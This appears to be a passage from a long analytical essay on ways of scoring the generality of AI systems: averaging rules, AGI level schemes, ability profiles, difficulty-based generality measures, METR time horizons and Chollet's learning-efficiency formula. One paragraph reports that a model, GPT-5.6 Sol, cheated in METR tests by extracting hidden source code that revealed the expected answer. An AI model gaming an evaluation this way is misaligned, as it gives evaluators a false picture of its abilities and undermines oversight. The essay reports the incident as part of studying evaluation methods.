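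The right rule depends on how the tasks fit together. If they are four separate jobs, and a person redoes whatever the model gets wrong, X saves more work and the arithmetic mean ranks the models correctly. If they are four steps in one project, each score is the chance of completing a step, and failures at different steps are independent, then the chances multiply. X finishes about 7% of projects and Y about 18%. The geometric mean gives the same ranking as these products.

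A strict evaluator might go further and use only the worst result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, and requires a system to pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level. This catches weaknesses that an average would hide. But adding another test can lower the score and never raise it, so a single test with a faulty answer key could give a good model a low score. Fourati also objects that the total doesn't change until the weakest score improves, so it tracks progress poorly.

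If we rank systems by how many tasks they pass, the ranking depends on the pass mark, as it did for the calculator and the early language model. Y passes more tasks than X with a pass mark of 0.5, but fewer with a pass mark of 0.8.

### Levels and grades

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known scheme for rating language models, and it rates depth and breadth separately. On its depth scale, an "Emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The Go program AlphaGo was Exceptional but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging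 but general.

A general system earns a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. In an invented example, a model performs at the 99th, 97th, 96th, 95th, 93rd, 92nd, 60th, 55th, 45th and 20th percentiles on ten tasks. If six tasks out of ten count as most, the model is Expert. If eight are necessary, it is Competent, and if nine are, it is only Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the necessary share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people have uneven abilities too. They leave the exact figure to later research, so two people can accept the scheme and still place the same model two levels apart.

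They also leave open which tasks to include. They don't require physical tasks, but they want tests of whether a system can learn new skills and ask for help when needed. They discuss five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. They argue that failing some of these may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. The cooking task also requires a robot, so including it rules out every text-only model.

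*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third value for breadth, "broad", between the scheme's original two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

| Grade | What the system masters | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
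| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None given |

Five grades are still coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and other software, yet both get G.3.

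More seriously, the grades depend on how the evaluator divides work into domains. Suppose a model masters language and mathematics but not vision, hearing or social judgement. It has mastered two domains out of five, so it gets G.3. If the evaluator splits mathematics into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, the same model gets G.4 because it has mastered a majority of the domains, six out of nine.

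### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The breakdown is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into a few broad ones and dozens of narrow ones.

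| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

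Each ability is divided into narrower parts with their own weights, such as 4% for induction and 1% for planning. The tests include filling in the missing letter in "do_r" and recalling the name of someone the system met the day before. One question tests whether the model will invent an answer when asked for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but don't supply a fixed dataset, so anyone can test a model with the best questions available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test. It also means the total partly depends on judgement, and they accept that different graders could reach different scores.

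The list of abilities and their equal weights are both choices that affect the score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten abilities come from a psychologists' list of 16, with six physical or sensory ones removed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor abilities half the total weight. Under that rule, a system that couldn't sense or move would score at most 50%.

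With equal weights, the total score also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. Memory appears three times in the table, so it counts for 30% of the total, while reasoning counts for 10%. If an evaluator merged the three kinds of memory into one ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to about 29%.

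Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory of abilities, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from the much later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests for machines. Evidence for the theory therefore doesn't automatically support those choices.

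The same paper warns that a test validated in people may measure something else in a machine. One of the working-memory tasks is to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. A person has to hold the numbers in mind to do this, but a language model can draw on the whole list in its input at every step, so a good result is weaker evidence of anything like human working memory.

It is also unclear what 57% is a percentage of. A score of 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a college degree isn't enough. They don't report scores for a sample of actual adults. Most well-educated people would presumably lose points somewhere, perhaps on musical judgement or calculus, so GPT-5 may have been closer to a typical adult than a score of 57% makes it seem.

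### What other averages do to GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. Yet they add up the ten scores, which lets high scores make up for low ones. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

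Fourati re-scored the profile with stricter averages. GPT-5's arithmetic mean in this version is 58%, a point higher than in the table above, while its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is zero. To avoid relying on any one mean, Fourati also averaged the power means over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The profile in the table has a geometric mean of about 15% with a floor of one millionth of full marks, and about 39% with a floor of 1%. The choice of floor has a large effect on the result, even though no test distinguishes a memory score of one millionth from a score of zero.

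Fourati's combined measure is less sensitive to the floor but still very strict. The system with amnesia, with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth, would get about 38% instead of 90%. Whether that is too low depends on the work, because such a system would be very good at answering one-off questions but unable to do a job that requires it to remember what happened last week.

Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for one version and 10% for another. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves and the share of human abilities it has are different quantities, and there is no reason for them to match. Models have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that they have more than 90% of human abilities.

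Fourati's other, more revealing experiment raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 54% and the harmonic mean from 0 to about 49%. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrinks from 57 points to about 11, so nearly the whole dispute about how to combine GPT-5's scores comes from a single zero.

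Whether that zero is right depends on what counts as the system. Developers can give a model a file for notes, or a very long text that contains everything it has seen so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long texts in place of memory a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness and breaks down over days or weeks of work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit it is awkward that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

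Testing the whole system seems like the right way to measure generality. A customer who wants an assistant to remember last week's instructions doesn't care whether it keeps them in the network or in a file. But the evaluator still has to check that notes in a file work over a long project, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail.

Fourati also applied the combined measure to four newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using 17 published benchmarks that cover science, coding, images and long documents. Models with similar arithmetic means could have sharply different combined scores. Fourati cautions that a score is only as meaningful as the benchmarks that go into it.

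### Profiles instead of totals

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not combine their scores into a single total. Their March 2026 framework has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back a wrong response. General knowledge and mathematics, which together make up a fifth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues, are not separate faculties here.

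In this procedure, evaluators test a system in each faculty on private tasks, whose answers it can't have seen in training. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. This supplies the human comparison that the 57% lacks. But Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure only with hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

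Whom a system is compared with can matter as much as which tasks it is given. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. Suppose 1% of adults can read Mongolian, and a model translates it as well as the median reader. The model is at the 50th percentile of those readers, which rates as only Competent, but it beats 99.5% of all adults. Comparison with skilled people is more useful to an employer hiring a translator, while comparison with all adults is a better test of whether a system has the range of an ordinary person.

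To get a single verdict from a profile, people still need a rule for combining its scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. This amounts to judging a system by its weakest faculty, which is a strict standard. If the faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so theua share would be higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only about 9% of people would meet the standard. A system could therefore fail this test of "typical" human generality when more than nine in ten people would fail it too.

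### Can a finite list stand for everything?

All of these schemes test a limited set of tasks and draw a conclusion about a much larger set. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), comparing general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Grover walks through rooms of oddly grouped objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark is also a finite collection that reflects its makers' choices, and that no such collection can stand for general ability.

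An evaluator with a stated purpose doesn't need a list of tasks that covers everything. No list does, and the no-free-lunch theorem suggests that "everything" wouldn't be a useful standard anyway. A firm, for example, can use last year's requests to its support desk as the distribution. If the model handles 300 of them, drawn at random, without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1% of the whole set. This inference from a finite sample is sound, at least until customers start asking for different things.

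The reply is much weaker for claims about human cognitive work as a whole, because nobody has a list of tasks to sample from. Morris and colleagues agree that listing every task is impossible. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they expect that the remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. Their expectation is plausible if many people with different interests are looking for failures, but less so if testers mostly add tasks that are easy to mark.

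Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of weights. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, and on every narrower part that they score. GPT-4 therefore cannot come out ahead under any set of weights on those abilities, or under any other combining rule in which a better result never lowers the total. This makes the claim that GPT-5 is at least as general as GPT-4 much more secure than the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, although someone could still add an eleventh ability at which GPT-4 does better.

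## Scoring generality by success at every task up to a given difficulty

We can't tell from GPT-5's score of 57% whether it lost points on tasks that almost everyone finds hard or on tasks that a child can do, because an average counts both kinds of failure the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a measure that distinguishes them. They reason that any agent with limited resources must fail at some tasks, so we shouldn't expect a general agent to do everything. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, and they define its capability as that level.

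This allows for an assistant that is very general but not very capable, because it can do many things but only simple ones. It also allows for a system that solves some very hard problems but fails at trivial ones.

Checking how much an agent's scores vary between tasks can fail to detect that kind of lopsidedness, because it ignores difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which two agents attempt six tasks and both average 0.625. The first gets part marks on every task, so its scores have a variance of only 0.016. The second does very well on four tasks and fails two completely, for a variance of 0.203. The first agent looks more general by this measure, but sorting the items by difficulty shows that it makes mistakes at every level and gets every item in one of four subject areas wrong. The second reliably solves the easy items and fails the hard ones.

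### Capability, spread and generality

The measure starts with a difficulty function, which gives each item a number h for how hard it is. For multiplication problems, h might be the number of digits. The agent characteristic curve then plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty, ψ(h), on a scale from 0 to 1. Four quantities follow from the curve:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- Moment: M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh
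- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve. Unlike an average score, it doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each difficulty. An agent that solves every easy item and no hard ones would score 90% on a test with 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, and 10% on a test with 10 easy and 90 hard, but the area under its curve would be the same on both tests.

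The moment M adds up the agent's successes, weighting each by its difficulty. For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when all the successes are at the easy end, where it equals Ψ²/2. So 2M − Ψ² is zero for an agent that succeeds at every item up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as successes move towards harder items.

The formulas are easier to interpret when the curve never rises. The agent can then be treated as having a breaking point in each kind of task, succeeding at everything easier and failing at everything harder. If every kind has the same number of items at each difficulty, Ψ is the average breaking point and S is their standard deviation. An agent with breaking points of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 in five kinds of task has a capability of 5 and a spread of 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for the case where the curve follows a normal distribution.

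### Four agents

Suppose task difficulties run from 0 to 10. Agent A succeeds at every task up to 5 and none beyond. Agent B succeeds half the time at every difficulty. Agent C succeeds at every task up to 8. Agent D fails every task up to 5 and succeeds at every harder one.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
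| B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| D | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

A, B and D would all score 50% on a test with items spread evenly over the range, but the measure distinguishes them. It also rates C as more capable than A but no more general, as the definition requires.

Agent B might be tossing a coin on every item, or it might have mastered half of all subjects and know nothing of the others. The measure does not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same curve and so the same spread. Yet a user could work well with the second kind of agent by giving it only the subjects it knows.

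The evaluator's choice of tasks therefore still matters. Dhar and colleagues describe measures of this kind as stable when the distribution of tasks shifts, which is true if only the proportions of easy and hard items change. But if B has mastered half the subjects and the evaluator drops the other half, B's spread falls from 5 to 0 and it is scored as perfectly general.

Generality also means little without capability, because an agent that fails every task has a capability of 0, a spread of 0 and infinite generality.

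### The normalised version

Because S is in units of difficulty, researchers can't compare spreads between a maze test and a chess tournament. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore rescale it. If q is the highest difficulty, an agent with a flat curve, like B, has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ). The worst possible agent, like D, has twice that. They define

s = √((S² − S²flat) / (S²max − S²flat))

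and take normalised generality γ to be −s, with a range from −1 to 1.

As printed, the formula doesn't work for the agents it is meant to reward. For A, the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25), or −1, which has no real square root. Getting the intended range requires taking the root of the fraction's absolute value and then restoring the sign. With this signed root, γ is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for D.

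The square root also makes small differences look larger. An agent whose squared spread is 10% below that of a flat curve gets a γ of about 0.32, which looks like nearly a third of the way to perfect generality.

### A different formula under the same name

Dhar and colleagues take the curve from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues and credit them for the relation between spread and generality. But they print a different formula for spread:

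S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the items the agent gets right. The formula measures how far the difficulties of those items lie from h̄, not how far the curve departs from a step function.

| Agent | Spread, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| B | 6.45 | 0.155 |
| C | 6.53 | 0.153 |
| D | 3.23 | 0.31 |

For A, h̄ is 2.5 and the integral is 5³/12, or about 10.4, whose square root is 3.23. For C, the integral is 8³/12, or about 42.7. So if A improves until it can do everything C does, its generality falls by half. C ranks slightly below B, which fails half of the easiest items. An agent that succeeded only at items with difficulties between 4.9 and 5.1 would score higher than all four, with a generality of about 39.

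The tie between A and D is worse, because Dhar and colleagues introduced the measure to distinguish such agents, which an average can't do. Dividing the integral by Ψ would make it a true variance and put C back above B, but A and D would still be tied.

The mistake is easy to fix by using the 2021 formula, which does what Dhar and colleagues wanted. It doesn't affect their argument that evaluators should look at the shape of the curve as well as its average height. But anyone who applied the measure to language models as their paper gives it would penalise the better ones.

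### People, programs and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on several sets of results. In one experiment, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The difficulty function used features such as the maze's size and the number of steps needed.

The average normalised generality was 0.31. With the signed root, that score corresponds to a squared spread only about 10% smaller than a flat curve's, so for a typical person the computed difficulty was a fairly weak predictor of which mazes they would solve. About 13% of the participants scored below zero.

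The researchers also looked for statistical factors behind the differences between people, and no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Such an analysis describes a population and can't identify which members are general. Some individuals scored as very general on the new measure even though the group showed no dominant factor. A few of them may have been lucky, since each was given only 23 mazes, but the two methods clearly measure different things. Capability and generality were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of 0.03.

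In another test, 48 people and 12 programs continued or completed series of letters. The test measured difficulty with Levin's Kt, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Two programs built to spot arithmetic progressions did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. An average score would have hidden that they solved some difficult series of that type but failed simple series that followed other patterns.

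However, a program that always answered "a" got a fairly high generality score, because "a" happened to be the answer to a few of the easy series. Preventing this would take more items, or better-balanced ones.

In a separate comparison between people and simple programs that learn from rewards, the programs had about the same capability as the people but higher generality, so people weren't always the more general group.

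In a memory test, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Most of the rats' accuracy changed little as the number of smells grew. Researchers who use this test often score a rat by its longest run of correct answers from the start, but that assumes the rat answers perfectly up to some limit and then fails.

A flat curve could mean either that the rats are unreliable at every level or that the number of smells isn't what makes a trial hard for a rat, and the curve alone doesn't show which. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the result as a reason to doubt that the rats have a fixed memory capacity. They also describe average generality as an indication of how well the difficulty function explains a group's behaviour, so average generality is partly a score for the function.

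The problem is clearest in their last example, in which 419 programs sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. The researchers tried two difficulty functions. One counts how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belong to another species. The other counts how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower.

| Difficulty function | Most capable program | Most general program | Correlation of capability with generality |
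|---|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers of other species | Neural network | Decision tree combined with naive Bayes | −0.32 |
| Questions in a decision tree | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | 0.11 |

Both rows used the same programs and flowers. Changing the difficulty function changed both winners and turned a negative relation between capability and generality into a weak positive one.

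### Language models that fail easy questions

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which would have made them general but not capable. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, reported less favorable results. The team, which included two of the 2021 researchers, tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They rated difficulty by features that people expect to matter, such as the number of carries in a sum.

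The models did worse on items that people would find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide to their performance. But even on the easiest items, at the left of the curve, they failed too often for people to rely on their answers. The larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on hard items, at the right of the curve. They also declined fewer questions than earlier models and gave more wrong answers instead.

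The strongest model in that study was GPT-4, and its specific failures are out of date. Current models can work through a problem before answering and can run code, so long sums and anagrams are not much of a test for them. But the pattern persists in programming jobs that take a skilled person a couple of hours. GPT-5 completed some of these every time and others never, as the METR results below show.

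A single difficulty scale may create some of this unevenness. The 18 demand scales of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a way to check this, because each has its own curve. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

Consider an invented model that copes with reasoning up to level 4 and knowledge up to level 2. It faces three items:

| Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Average demand | Result |
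|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Success |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Failure |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Failure |

An evaluator who used average demand as the difficulty function would see the model succeed at one of three tasks at difficulty 3 and conclude that it was erratic, even though all three results are predictable with two scales.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues made better-than-chance predictions for unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that real models behave partly like this. Their method produces a separate curve for each of 18 abilities rather than a single generality score. Anyone who wants one number has to decide how to combine the curves, and the same choice caused trouble for averages. The scales also reflect human ideas about what makes a question demanding, because people wrote the descriptions of each level.

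### Difficulty as the time a person needs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses an easily understood difficulty function, the time a task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues introduced the approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on each task several times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

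The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. The system usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works on its own for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

This is an agent characteristic curve with human time as the difficulty. The 50% horizon corresponds to capability. The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons indicates the spread, because an agent whose curve was a sharp step would have the same horizon at 50%, 80% and 99%. For a logistic curve, the spread is about 1.31 times this gap, measured in doublings.

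GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 Is Already So Strong, Why Do We Still Refuse to Call It AGI?", 2026).

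| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Spread, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 720 minutes | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 4.4 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Astra is much more capable than GPT-5 and somewhat less general. The comparison is unreliable, because the two pairs of figures may not come from the same tasks and estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

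The fitted curves also cross at a task length of about a minute and a half, which implies that GPT-5 is the more reliable of the two on anything shorter. That is hard to believe, and it probably comes from fitting one symmetrical curve to tasks of very different lengths. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks or a change of method could shift them a lot.

It is safer to use METR's own summary of the trend, which is that 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways. If they double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, and the curve shifts to the right without getting steeper. In that case, models have become far more capable on software tasks without becoming noticeably more general, in the sense of having a cleaner boundary between what they can and can't do.

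GPT-5's results show why such a slope is gradual. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Luck on individual attempts can't explain the first two groups, so those tasks differ in some way that affects GPT-5's success but isn't captured by how long they take a human.

### How far to trust the clock

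Human time is a noisy measure of difficulty even for people. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

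Long tasks raise a further problem, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and it came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is more than three times the 12 hours that Huxiu gives for Astra. But the human times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, so part of the difficulty scale now depends on someone's judgement of how long a job would take.

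Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. A cheat that works only on some tasks can raise the curve at difficulties the model couldn't otherwise reach, which affects both spread and capability.

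The generality score also depends on the scale used for difficulty. METR sensibly counts in doublings, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. In an invented example, model E can do half of all kinds of task if they take a person up to one minute, and the other half if they take up to 16 minutes. For model F, the limits are one hour and four hours.

| Model | Breaking points | Spread in minutes | Spread in doublings |
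|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 and 16 minutes | 7.5 | 2 |
| F | 60 and 240 minutes | 90 | 1 |

F is more general if we measure difficulty in doublings, and E is more general if we measure it in minutes, even though both scales put the tasks in the same order and neither model's results have changed. Normalising doesn't help, since the normalised scores also reverse on a scale that stops at eight hours. Only agents that succeed at every task up to some difficulty and fail every harder one keep the same generality however we stretch the scale, because their spread is always zero.

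Doubling the human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for a machine, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI. The relation was roughly linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's curve falls within the flat stretch, its successes may look more scattered than they are, because tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for it.

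### Hard for whom?

All of these functions are meaningful only if difficulty can be fixed before anyone looks at the system's results. Otherwise, one could give any agent a spread of zero, and so make it perfectly general, by assigning low difficulties to the items it solved and high ones to the items it failed. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar problem, because any agent can score near the top under some choice of weights.

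Using other systems' results avoids that circle, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe several ways to do it. In a chess tournament, for example, the difficulty of a game can be the opponent's final score. With AI systems, however, the outcome depends on which other systems are in the sample. Suppose nine ordinary models solve item X but not item Y, and one specialist solves Y but not X. X is the easy item, and the specialist looks odd. If a developer adds 20 copies of the specialist, which costs almost nothing, 21 of 30 models solve Y and only 9 solve X, so Y becomes the easy item and the specialist is scored as the generalist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer difficulty functions based on the items themselves for this reason.

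Human difficulty doesn't change in that way, but it can be the wrong standard for a machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is slow and error-prone for a person and trivial for a calculator. On a human scale, a program that could do that but couldn't tell whether a sentence was sarcastic would seem to succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. If difficulty were measured by the computing power each task requires, the program's successes and failures might follow it quite closely. The letter-series result, in which people were more general than most of the programs, has a similar weakness, because Levin's Kt happens to match what people find hard unusually well, which gives them an advantage on spread.

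The measure works across subjects only if their difficulties are also comparable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time horizons to other work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew at similar rates in these domains but started from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model's breaking points were distributed evenly over a factor of 1,000, that alone would give it a spread of about 2.9 doublings, which a horizon measured only on software tasks can't show.

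Even within one field, two jobs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR figures from another index of model ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the estimation is unlikely to account for a gap of that size. The need for judgement seems to explain part of it. METR asked models in its November tests to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*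 (2026).

Which difficulty scale to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A manager deciding which jobs to give a model needs a human scale, one based on how hard tasks are for people, because the manager will judge from experience which jobs are easy, and nobody checks for failures on those. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the jobs are hard for the model. A realist looking for a capacity inside the model needs a scale based on what the tasks demand of the model, and a flat curve on a human scale is not evidence that the capacity is missing.

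Evaluators can test a difficulty function before relying on it by setting it with one group of systems and checking whether success still falls as difficulty rises in systems they held back. According to Fithian's analysis, the time humans need for a software task is a fairly good guide to its relative difficulty for AI when that time is under two minutes or over half an hour, but a very weak guide in between.

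## Scoring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new tasks

A time horizon or an average score across tasks measures only what a system can do when tested. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence must also account for how the system acquired its skills. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, so two equally skilled systems can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed far more practice or far more help from its programmers.

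This is a realist definition, because an ability to learn quickly would explain why a system succeeds at many different tasks. It also led to the ARC-AGI tests. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on all three versions.

### Skill without intelligence

Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it meets along with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With unlimited practice data, the program could become superb at any video game, because it would always have stored something close to the current situation. But practice never makes it better at handling situations unlike those it has met, so its skill can keep rising while its ability to learn stays the same.

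A programmer can also supply the skill directly. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle and writes the method as a program, the program can solve only those puzzles. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The intelligence belongs to the engineer, who could do the same for many other kinds of puzzle.

He therefore separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. It isn't obvious where a language model belongs in this scheme. If the learner is the training procedure, the finished model is only a product, like the engineer's program. But a finished model can also learn a new task from examples in its input. The ARC-AGI tests make sense for language models only if we treat the model as the learner, and then everything it learned in training counts as knowledge it started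 with.

### The formula

In Chollet's scheme, a system practises a task for a while and then faces new situations from the same task without any more learning. Leaving out a step that averages over the different ways the practice could go, its intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
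- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information that the practice offers, relative to the size of the solution.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has the unpractised system and the simplest program that handles the practice situations perfectly.

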